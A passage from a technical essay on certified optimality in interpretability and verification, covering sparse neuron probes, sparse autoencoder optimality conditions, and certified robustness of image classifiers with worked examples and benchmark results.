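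This kind of filter can remove the best answer. Let c be 1 for French text and 0 otherwise, and let u be an unrelated signal that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Neuron A has activation c + u and neuron B has activation u. If half the texts are French, A alone classifies 75% of them correctly, because an activation of 1 occurs for both French and other text. A minus B equals c, so the pair classifies every text correctly. But B's average activation is the same for French and other text, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. If 50 other neurons show any difference at all, the filter removes B before the exact method runs, and the solver will correctly certify some other pair as the best among the neurons that remain.

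There were further gaps between the proof and the published scores. The exact method had a 60-second limit, which it often reached at larger k, and a run that stops there has no proof of optimality. The team often had to set the ridge penalty fairly high to make the search finish. The certified objective also used the hinge loss of a support vector machine, but the team then fitted a logistic regression to the chosen neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using fast shortcuts to find promising neurons and exact methods to improve and verify the choice. This is sensible, as long as the reader knows that the verification covers only the neurons that passed the filter.

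Some neurons in the middle layers responded almost only to French, or to code written in Go. Many neurons in early layers each responded to several unrelated phrases, yet the summed activations of three of them identified "social security" almost perfectly. Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, though not for every property.

A neuron could also score well on a concept while responding mostly to something else. One neuron recognised the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. The rest was section headings, which were too rare among the randomly drawn counterexamples to lower the score. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a "falsehood" neuron, using true and false factual statements, and didn't find one. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy reached 90% only with about 1,024 neurons. They think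 even this large probe was detecting words to which the model gave a low probability, rather than falsehood itself.

### Certifying larger problems

Solvers have improved a great deal since then. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi's 2025 method handles generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. It solves the perspective relaxation mostly by multiplying matrices by vectors, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) adds a proof that the bounds converge quickly. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) describes a way to process many branches of the search at once. *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (Lucas, Meng and Mazumder, 2026) does something similar for linear regression.

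The table gives some of the problems that the 2025 method and Liu and Lodi's 2026 solver brought to a gap of zero.

| Year | Problem | Observations | Features | k | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Cancer drug response (linear) | 822 | 2,300 | 5 | 41 |
| 2025 | Synthetic (linear) | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 79 |
| 2025 | Synthetic (logistic) | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 626 |
| 2025 | Drug discovery (logistic) | 1,150 | 91,598 | 15 | 91 |
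| 2026 | Bank customers (linear) | 4,459 | 4,735 | 10 | 52 |
| 2026 | Drug discovery (logistic) | 2,300 | 89,989 | 45 | 2,198 |
| 2026 | Synthetic (logistic) | 500 | 500 | 10 | 4,348 |

On the bank-customer problem, the commercial solver Gurobi still had a gap of 100% after three hours.

The smallest problem in the table took the longest. With only 500 observations, many sets of ten features fit about equally well, and Liu and Lodi's solver examined 3.76 million branches to rule out the alternatives. In the same series of tests, a problem with 16,000 observations and 16,000 features needed 3,865 branches. Correlation between features also matters. With 1,000 features, the solver in the March 2026 paper examined 1,121 branches when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5. Liu and Lodi's solver examined 742,719 branches on a similar problem with a correlation of 0.9.

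A layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has 16,384 neurons. Some of the synthetic problems have nearly as many features (16,000), and the drug-discovery problems have more than five times as many. It therefore looks feasible to get a certificate for a whole layer without filtering its neurons first, at least with plenty of labelled text. However, none of the test problems used a network's activations, and neurons that respond to overlapping things could make the search much slower.

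### When the best fit predicts worse

Even a certificate for a whole layer would apply only to the training data. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, whose paper revived best subset selection, reported simulations in which the method consistently predicted new data better than the lasso. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) reran and extended the comparison in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, and found that which method predicts best depends on how noisy the data are.

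Hastie and colleagues use the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the rest. At a ratio of s, even a perfect model explains only s/(1 + s) of the variance. The original simulations used ratios from about 2 to 10. At a ratio of 6, 86% of the variance is explainable, which Hastie and colleagues call "unheard of" in practice. They consider 20%, a ratio of 0.25, more typical of noisy observational data. In their simulations, the lasso generally did better at low ratios and best subset selection did better at high ones.

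Suppose there are 100 labelled examples and 1,000 independent neurons, all unrelated to the label. By chance, the strongest correlation in the sample will typically be about 0.34. With everything scaled to a variance of 1, the best one-neuron regression gives that neuron a weight of 0.34. On new data its squared error is 1 + 0.34², about 12% worse than always predicting the average. The lasso would pick the same neuron but shrink its weight. At half the weight, its error is only about 3% worse. But if a neuron's true correlation with the label is 0.9, halving its weight raises the error from 0.19 to 0.39.

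Hastie and colleagues found that a version of the lasso that can undo some of the shrinking performed best overall. Forward stepwise selection, which adds one variable at a time and never removes any, predicted about as well as the exact optimum throughout. The ridge penalty in the newer certified methods shrinks weights too, so noise should affect those methods less than plain best subset selection. Probing for French is also a low-noise task, since the labels are nearly always right and examples are plentiful. A probe for deception, trained on a few hundred examples that people disagree about, would be much closer to the conditions in which the exact optimum predicts poorly.

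### Information the model has but may not use

Even a probe that predicts perfectly on new text shows only that the information is present in the activations. The probe's objective depends on the activations and the labels, not on what later layers do with the activations, so the certificate would still be valid if someone overwrote every later layer with random numbers.

To find out whether a model uses a neuron, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and measure the effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues fixed their French neurons at zero, an intervention called ablation, and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating a single neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% and left other languages almost unaffected. This is good evidence that the model uses the neuron, which a probe score could not have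 provided. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the loss rose by only 0.2%. A stricter test would replace the neuron's activation on a French sentence with its activation on an English one, because zero may be a value that the later layers rarely receive in that context.

The neurons for facts about people did worse. Some predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, but ablating them one at a time barely changed the model's answers to questions about those facts. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. An earlier part of the model may already have computed the fact, so that these neurons only react to it, or several neurons may carry the same information, so that the model doesn't need any one of them.

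Ablating all the redundant neurons together would help to separate these explanations, but a k-sparse probe is a poor way to find them. If two neurons carry the same information, adding the second doesn't improve the probe's score, so the best probe may omit it. Liu and Lodi's solver can collect every set of at most k features whose score is within a chosen margin of the optimum, much as TreeFARMS does for decision trees. Applied to activations, it would give researchers a list of substitutes to ablate along with the original neuron. If the model's answers then change, the model was using at least some of these neurons. If they don't, the fact may still be reaching the output through another layer, which a probe on this one cannot detect.

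## What a sparse dictionary of features looks like at its optimum

Unlike a probe, which can only look for a concept that someone has already labelled, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network that rewrites each of a language model's activation vectors as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what a direction means from the texts that activate it. The method assumes the superposition hypothesis, that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap. One widely used dictionary for GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 24,576 directions for activations of only 768 numbers each.

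Nobody has proved any sparse dictionary of features optimal, but Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, works out what an optimal one would have to look like.

### The objective

Let x be the activation vector for one token. The SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_m w_m,

where b is a fixed offset, the w's are the dictionary's directions and the z's say how much of each direction to use. The list of z's is the token's code. A direction together with its amounts is a feature, and the feature is active on a token if its z is above zero. Training looks for the dictionary, offset and codes that minimise the average over all tokens of

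(squared length of the reconstruction error) + 2λ × (sum of the z's),

with every z at least zero and every w of length 1. The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the limit on length, one could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making the directions longer and the amounts smaller.

To compute each token's code, a standard SAE's encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. It doesn't search for the best code. Dorrell leaves out the encoder and studies only the objective.

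### Two features that cannot coexist

Suppose 5% of tokens are about labradors and another 5% are about other dogs. The model represents "dog" by a direction w₁ and "labrador" by a perpendicular direction w₂. The activation is w₁ for other dogs, w₁ + w₂ for labradors and zero for everything else. The natural dictionary contains w₁ and w₂ and reconstructs every activation perfectly. The z's on a labrador token add up to 2.

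If we tilt the labrador direction slightly towards "dog", so that it points along w₂ + εw₁, a labrador token needs √(1 + ε²) of "labrador" but only 1 − ε of "dog", because the tilted direction supplies the rest. The reconstruction is still perfect, but at ε = 0.1 the z's add up to 1.905. The total keeps falling until ε reaches 1, where the token needs no "dog" and the total is √2, about 1.41. The natural dictionary is therefore not even a local optimum, since an arbitrarily small tilt improves it.

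The improved dictionary has a "dog" feature that is active for every dog except labradors, a pattern known as feature absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the result for any such probabilities and credits it to Chanin and colleagues.

If some tokens contained the labrador direction without the dog direction, tilting would worsen their reconstruction, because the amount of "dog" can't go below zero to cancel the surplus. With a small λ, the tilt would then stop at a small angle. Dorrell's condition makes this precise. For any feature d, each token on which d is inactive gives a point whose coordinates are the amounts of the other features, each divided by that feature's average over all tokens. A separate vector has one entry for each of the other features, equal to 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between that feature's direction and d's. At a local optimum,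 this vector must lie in the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

With only one other feature, j, the region is an interval. If d and j are both inactive on some token, the interval starts at zero and the condition becomes

1 − cos θ ≤ (largest amount of j while d is inactive) / (average amount of j).

In the natural dictionary, "labrador" is active only when "dog" is active, so the right side of the condition is 0. The two directions are perpendicular, so the left side is 1 and the condition fails. With a right side of 0, it could hold only if the directions were identical. An optimal dictionary therefore has no feature that is active only when another is. After absorption, "labrador" is active without "dog" at 20 times its average amount, while the left side is about 0.29, so the pair easily meets the condition.

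### Patterns that come from the objective

Feature splitting has the same cause. A small SAE may have one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger one has separate features for base64 digits, base64 letters and so on. A general feature alongside its special cases would break Dorrell's condition, but a set of mutually exclusive special cases can satisfy it.

Splitting also continues as the dictionary grows. If a token uses two perpendicular features in amounts 3 and 4, its z's add up to 7. A single feature pointing at the activation would need only 5. A dictionary with enough room can therefore always lower the penalty by replacing a combination with a dedicated feature. Dorrell shows that in a wide enough dictionary, one feature per data point is a global optimum. A smaller dictionary can do equally well if many data points lie in the same direction from b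 or within a distance λ of b.

A third pattern appeared in SAEs for Gemma 2, a Google language model. Some features were active on 10% to 50% of tokens and came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Dorrell solves a simple case in which each activation is a single number. For small λ, the best offset b is the median. If more than half of the data share the lowest value, that value is the median, and one direction is enough to represent the rest. Otherwise there are data on both sides of the median, and the dictionary needs two opposite directions because the z's can't be negative. The pairs in Gemma 2 disappeared when researchers allowed negative z's.

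None of these patterns is good evidence about how the network itself works. Even if the model had a general concept of base64, the objective would split it into several features, so feature splitting doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

Absorption can also make a feature an unreliable detector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may fail to activate on "short" because a separate "short" feature has absorbed that case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 across a range of dictionaries, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Researchers can find the gaps by comparing the feature with a linear probe for the same concept, but this again requires labels.

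### Why there is no certificate for the whole dictionary

Finding the best code for a token is a convex problem when the dictionary is fixed, and duality can certify the answer, as it does for sparse probes. Choosing the directions and codes together is not a convex problem, so a solution may be far from the best even if no small change improves it.

Dorrell shows that the problem becomes convex if the dictionary is wide enough. He replaces the codes of N data points with an N × N table Q that holds the dot product of every pair of codes. The objective is convex in Q, but Q has to come from non-negative codes with no more entries than the dictionary has features. That limit on the number of entries makes the problem non-convex. Any table that comes from non-negative codes can also come from non-negative codes with at most N(N + 1)/2 entries, so the limit has no effect once the dictionary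 has that many features.

For the 65,024 tokens in one of Dorrell's test samples, this would take 2.1 billion features. Even with that many features, deciding whether a given table comes from non-negative codes is NP-hard. A certified optimum at that width would also be useless as an explanation, because it could assign a separate feature to every data point.

Dorrell also gives a test that needs much less computation. If a dictionary is locally optimal and no data point's reconstruction error is longer than λ, the dictionary is globally optimal, and no wider dictionary could achieve a lower objective. Dictionaries in practical use fail it by a wide margin. For the GPT-2 dictionary with 24,576 features, λ is about 3% of an activation's distance from the mean. The dictionary leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 37% of that distance. This shows, unsurprisingly,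 that adding features would lower the objective. It doesn't show whether a better dictionary of the same size exists, which is what a user would want to know.

### How training falls short of the optimum

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies the points where training can get stuck. For example, suppose two concepts with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur together, and an SAE has two features. One feature responds to both concepts and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the other is never active. The squared error is ½ for each concept, although it would be zero if each concept had its own feature. Changing only the encoder or only the feature directions doesn't reduce the error. The paper calls this a spurious partial minimum and proves that one exists for almost any grouping of concepts in which some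 feature responds to several of them, provided an encoder can produce that grouping.

A partial minimum is easier to escape than a local minimum, because changing the encoder and the directions together may still lower the loss. But there is some evidence that real training runs get stuck at partial minima. Tang and colleagues trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and reached a lower final loss when they restarted inactive features during training.

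They also prove that a dictionary can reach zero error without containing any of the true directions. Their objective has no sparsity penalty. Many recent SAEs also omit it and instead allow at most k active features per token, a design called top-k. With the same two concepts, a dictionary could contain three features of length 1 that point along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Every non-negative mixture of the two concepts is then an exact combination of at most two of these features, yet each feature is at least 45 degrees away from both concepts. A limit of k = 2 would allow this solution, but a sparsity penalty would exclude it when the concepts occur one at a time, because the z's add up to 1.41 instead of 1.

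The encoder causes a separate shortfall. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard SAE encoder can't recover every sparse code that a network has compressed into fewer dimensions, even when the compression allows exact recovery. Before the encoder sets negative values to zero, its outputs are a linear function of x, so they can vary in only as many dimensions as x has, which is too few to reach every possible code. The difference between the encoder's codes and the best ones is the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

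In O'Neill and colleagues' synthetic tests, solving for each code separately produced codes that correlated with the true ones over 10% more strongly than a standard SAE's did. Results on GPT-2 were less clear. The researchers had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature would be active. Features from an SAE with a more complex encoder had a median F1 score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for a standard SAE. But features from a method that solves for each code separately also scored only about 0.6. O'Neill and colleagues attribute that low score to poor training. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that closing the gap makes GPT-2's features easier to understand.

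### When the optimum is the true dictionary

Under the right assumptions, the optimum does recover the true features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this for an SAE trained on reconstruction error alone. They assume that:

- activations are linear combinations of true features, which occur independently of one another;
- each feature is so rare that almost no token contains more than one;
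- no two feature directions are at an angle of less than 90 degrees;
- the SAE has at least as many features as there are true ones.

If the numbers of features are equal, the optimum is also unique, apart from the order of the features. This is consistent with the labrador example, because a labrador feature that occurs only with "dog" is not independent of the "dog" feature.

When several features occur together, recovery can fail badly. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions and mostly cancel. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third seems absent.

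Language models don't appear to meet these conditions. O'Neill and colleagues' GPT-2 SAE used about 36 features per token on average. The condition on angles is even harder to satisfy, because a space can hold at most twice as many directions that meet it as it has dimensions. For GPT-2 small, that limit is 1,536, a sixteenth of the size of the dictionary Dorrell tested. Barez and colleagues also think heavily overlapping directions are probably unavoidable in large language models.

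Still, the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for good recovery. Tang and colleagues generated synthetic activations from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, with about ten features active at a time. A top-k SAE recovered 85% of the features almost exactly, while a standard SAE with a sparsity penalty recovered none that accurately. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) goes beyond describing the optimum and proves that a modified training algorithm finds all the true features under its own statistical model.

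To test such assumptions on a language model, one can count the active features per token, measure the angles between directions and check which features occur together. But these measurements describe the learned dictionary, and nobody has a list of the model's true features to compare it with. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) therefore ask an easier question, which is whether two training runs on the same data give nearly the same dictionary and codes. They prove that the runs do if the reconstruction error is low, the features active on any two tokens, taken together, are close to perpendicular, and features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The condition on angles is easy to estimate for a trained SAE because it concerns only combinations that occur.

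They then trained top-k SAEs with different random seeds on Pythia-160M and matched up the features of each pair of runs. The average cosine between matched directions was 0.81, but of the features that either run activated on a token, only about 40% were active in both. Allowing negative activations raised this agreement to 63%. A more flexible encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of all the variants on this model, but its agreement was only 38%. An SAE can therefore do better on its objective and be less reproducible.

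If two runs disagree about which features are present, at least one of them has the wrong list. Agreement is weaker evidence that the list is right, because the objective favours absorption in every run. The "dog" feature, for example, could fail to fire on labradors in all of them.

### Dorrell's conditions on a real dictionary

Dorrell tested the 24,576-feature dictionary, which other researchers had trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using web text. On new samples of the same kind of text, none of the 14 million ordered pairs of reasonably active features broke the two-feature condition. Including rarer features raised the number of pairs to 77 million, again with no violations. Dorrell also took the 25 features that came closest to failing and tested each against sets of up to 100 others, finding no violations.

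Another measurement suggests that training had come close to a local optimum. At an optimum, the remaining error along an active feature's direction equals λ. Dorrell calculated a typical λ of 2.32 for this SAE and measured a median remaining error of 2.38.

Passing the two-feature condition is weak evidence, because a single token on which "labrador" is active without "dog" can be enough to pass. A dictionary can still fail, and this one did when Dorrell applied it to some data it wasn't trained for. On the model's other layers, it produced no violations at layers 7 and 9, 3 at layer 10, 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. It produced none on English Wikipedia, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Code was also the only kind of text on which it failed a related test, which checks whether the reconstruction error contains patterns that an optimal dictionary would have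 captured.

One violation on French text involves a feature that responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia, this feature is active so widely that a grammatical feature for words like "as" is never active without it. On web text, the two are almost never active together. In Python code, a feature that marks islands and beaches on web text is active only where a feature for stray spaces is also active. Anyone who had labelled the first feature "islands" from web text would misread it in Python code.

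## Certified robustness of image classifiers

A robustness certificate, unlike the optimality certificates for rule lists and probes, is a behavioural guarantee. It is a proof that a classifier f gives the same label to every input near a given input x₀:

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x within a distance ε of x₀,

where f(x) is the predicted class.

Researchers began proving robustness because an attacker can usually make a network mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly, with changes too small for people to see. Tests can find such changes but can't rule them out. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, stores each image as 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. If each number may move by up to two levels, one photograph has about 10^2147 variants. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*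 that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

Two common measures of distance are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single number, and ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Both usually apply to pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a change of two levels is 2/255.

### Bounding the worst case

A verifier turns the property into an optimisation problem. The margin is the network's score for the predicted class minus its score for a rival class. If the smallest margin within the radius is above zero for every rival, the label cannot change. The verifier computes a lower bound on this margin, as CORELS does for its own objective, but it searches over inputs to the model instead of explanations. It can stop as soon as the bound is positive, without closing the gap.

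The bounds that need the least computation come from interval propagation, which passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of how these bounds can be too loose. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the results to get 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval propagation keeps only the range of each intermediate result, −2 to 2, so it gives a range of −4 to 4 for the sum.

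A method called CROWN avoids this by writing each bound as a linear function of the original inputs, so the x₂ terms cancel. The difference grows quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the inner layers, the final lower bound changed by 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons and by 792 in one with six.

Most of these networks also apply a ReLU between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU isn't linear, so CROWN encloses it between two lines. If a neuron's input can range from l (negative) to u (positive), the upper line runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α between 0 and 1.

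Suppose, for example, that x can be anything from −1 to 1 and the margin is

0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 0.5).

The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0.5, so the label never changes. A verifier could prove this in three steps.

1. With intervals, the first ReLU is at most 1 and the second is at least 0. The margin is therefore at least −0.4, which proves nothing.
2. With lines, the first ReLU is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at least α(x − 0.5). The best slope is α = 1/4, which raises the bound to −0.15.
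3. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0. If x is negative, both ReLUs return zero and the margin is 0.6. If x is zero or more, the first ReLU simply returns x, and α = 1/2 gives a bound of 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete.

α,β-CROWN does this for whole networks. It tunes the slopes α with gradient methods and uses dual variables β to include each branch's condition in the bound, so it doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for each branch. This lets a GPU bound thousands of branches at once. The problem is still NP-complete, and in the worst case the number of branches doubles with every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative, so a verifier may time out before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

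### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues use a different method, which doesn't require access to the network's internals. They replace f with a smoothed classifier g. To label an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, labels each copy with f, and returns the most common label.

Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and let pB be an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The theorem is that g returns the same label for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

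R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The theorem holds because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so the probability that f assigns a given label cannot differ much between the two sets. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible f divides the space of images with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. For that f, a change of length d lowers the probability of the top label from 99% to Φ(2.326 − d/0.5). The probability is still 63% at d = 1 and reaches 50% at d = 1.16, where the label can flip. Because such an f is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

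The theorem holds for any f, so it applies to networks of any size. Researchers have since adapted it to circuit discovery. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on full-resolution images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table below gives the original results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a proved radius at least as large as the one in the first column.

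| ℓ2 radius | Ordinary accuracy of g | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

The certificate applies only to g. A company that certified g but deployed f, to avoid labelling many noisy copies of each image, would have no guarantee.

The certificate is also only probabilistic, because nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then by the rule of three pA is above 0.9997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.72 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 2.01, so ten times as many samples add only 0.29. At 95% confidence, up to one certificate in 20 could be false. A user who wants more confidence must accept a smaller radius or draw more samples.

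### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Verification researchers hold a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, in which every tool tries the same problems on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven entered in 2026, and the results are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

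α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year from 2021 to 2024. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A close second, with 3,108, was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the image problems.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
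|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ResNets (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Size alone doesn't determine what a verifier can handle. Some VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, while others cover all 150,528 pixel values. The transformers are tiny but contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, each of which needs its own enclosure. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the transformers, because their problem set excludes those that a basic CROWN-like method could already prove.

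Accuracy also falls. Kaulen trained six image networks to be easy to certify and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. For changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design had 57.2% and 35.5%.

Certified accuracy can be low because the verifier timed out, even if the network is robust. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, a wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 66.0% for a narrower one, but α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. The wider network's true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.6%, and the narrower one's as high as 72.6%, so it is unknown which is more robust.

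A verifier's answer of "proved" also does not yet come with a certificate that others can check. The competition generally accepts this answer unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and reports a proof if the sampled outputs look safe. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but the tool gave 204 of them in the main track and received only two penalties for errors of any kind. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This might be a real advance, but the problems are a poor test of soundness because their proposers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

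### The distance to language models

The competition's closest benchmark to language is safeNLP. A language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The verifier has to prove that every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. But the proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model, and a counterexample may be a point that no actual sentence produces.

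*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verifiers to single layers of GPT-2 and of language models with up to about two billion parameters. They report that the verifiers don't yet scale to a full model because the enclosures become too loose over successive layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops tighter enclosures for small transformers, shaped around actual paraphrases. *BlockCert* (2025) covers larger models, including the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, but relies partly on measured errors and disclaims any formal guarantee for all inputs.

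Memory is another obstacle. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two GPUs and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks, but the bounds did not change, so loose bounds remain loose.

Even a perfect verifier would often be unable to certify a language model's prediction as robust, because small changes to the input can alter it. In Ladner and Althoff's tests, replacing one word with a synonym changed the predicted next token 21% of the time. Some of those changes may be harmless, since a sentence can have several good continuations. Requiring the output to stay the same is therefore reasonable when classifying a photograph of a cat, but not for much of what a language model does.

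### Robust and wrong

A classifier that labels every image "cat" has a robustness certificate with an infinite radius for every image. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, it would be right 10% of the time. Certified accuracy reveals this failure because it counts an image only if the predicted label is correct.

That remedy requires the correct label, which is available for test images but not for new photographs the classifier is used on. The operator can still run the verifier or the smoothing procedure on a new image, but the result may be a valid certificate for a wrong answer. The smoothed classifier in the first row of the 2019 results mislabels 33% of test images, and the theorem does not rule out certified robustness on those images.

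A small change to an input sometimes ought to change its label. Suppose the true class is "positive" when a number x is above zero and "negative" otherwise. For the input 0.3 and a radius of 0.5, a perfect classifier fails the robustness test, because −0.1 is within the radius and belongs to the other class. Any classifier that passes must be wrong somewhere in that range. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that making an image classifier less sensitive to small changes can make it ignore changes that matter. An ℓ2 radius of 3 lets nine pixel values go from black to white. Nine pixels are trivial in a large photograph, but in a small image of a handwritten digit they could be part of a pen stroke. A smaller radius reduces this risk but weakens the guarantee.

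For large photographs the opposite problem is more serious, because the radius excludes most of the changes that people care about. Brightening all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image by one level out of 255 is invisible, but it moves the image an ℓ2 distance of √150,528/255, or 1.52. A certificate with a radius of 1 doesn't cover this change, or larger ones such as fog, a new camera angle or a different animal of the same class.

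One reply is to certify changes that have a physical meaning. A VNN-COMP benchmark called MetaRoom covers tiny movements of a camera indoors, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 problems. Another benchmark uses a generative model to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the task is to prove that the classifier labels them all correctly. Several tools settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8. Such a proof is closer to what a user would want, but it covers only the slanted digits that the generative model can produce, and someone still has to check that real handwriting resembles them.

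### Real numbers and rounded ones

A verifier normally proves its result for a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed program rounds. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that this difference had made two verifiers unsound. Careful verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, so that the exact value always lies between them. Szász and colleagues, whose specially built networks defeated every verifier they tested, explain that the deployed program's output can still fall outside these bounds, because the program also rounds, possibly in a different order. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the proof would still be about the real-number network.

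Szász and colleagues also prove that the bounds do hold for the deployed program if it always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier's intervals follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules. When the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for the worst one. They show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find the worst order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

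A verifier does not need to find the worst order of additions if it allows for at least as much rounding error as any order could cause. By a textbook bound, adding 1,000 numbers of size 1 in single precision gives an error of at most about 0.06, whatever the order. This allowance is usually far larger than the actual error, and it accumulates over many layers. If the proved margin exceeds the total allowance, rounding cannot change the label.

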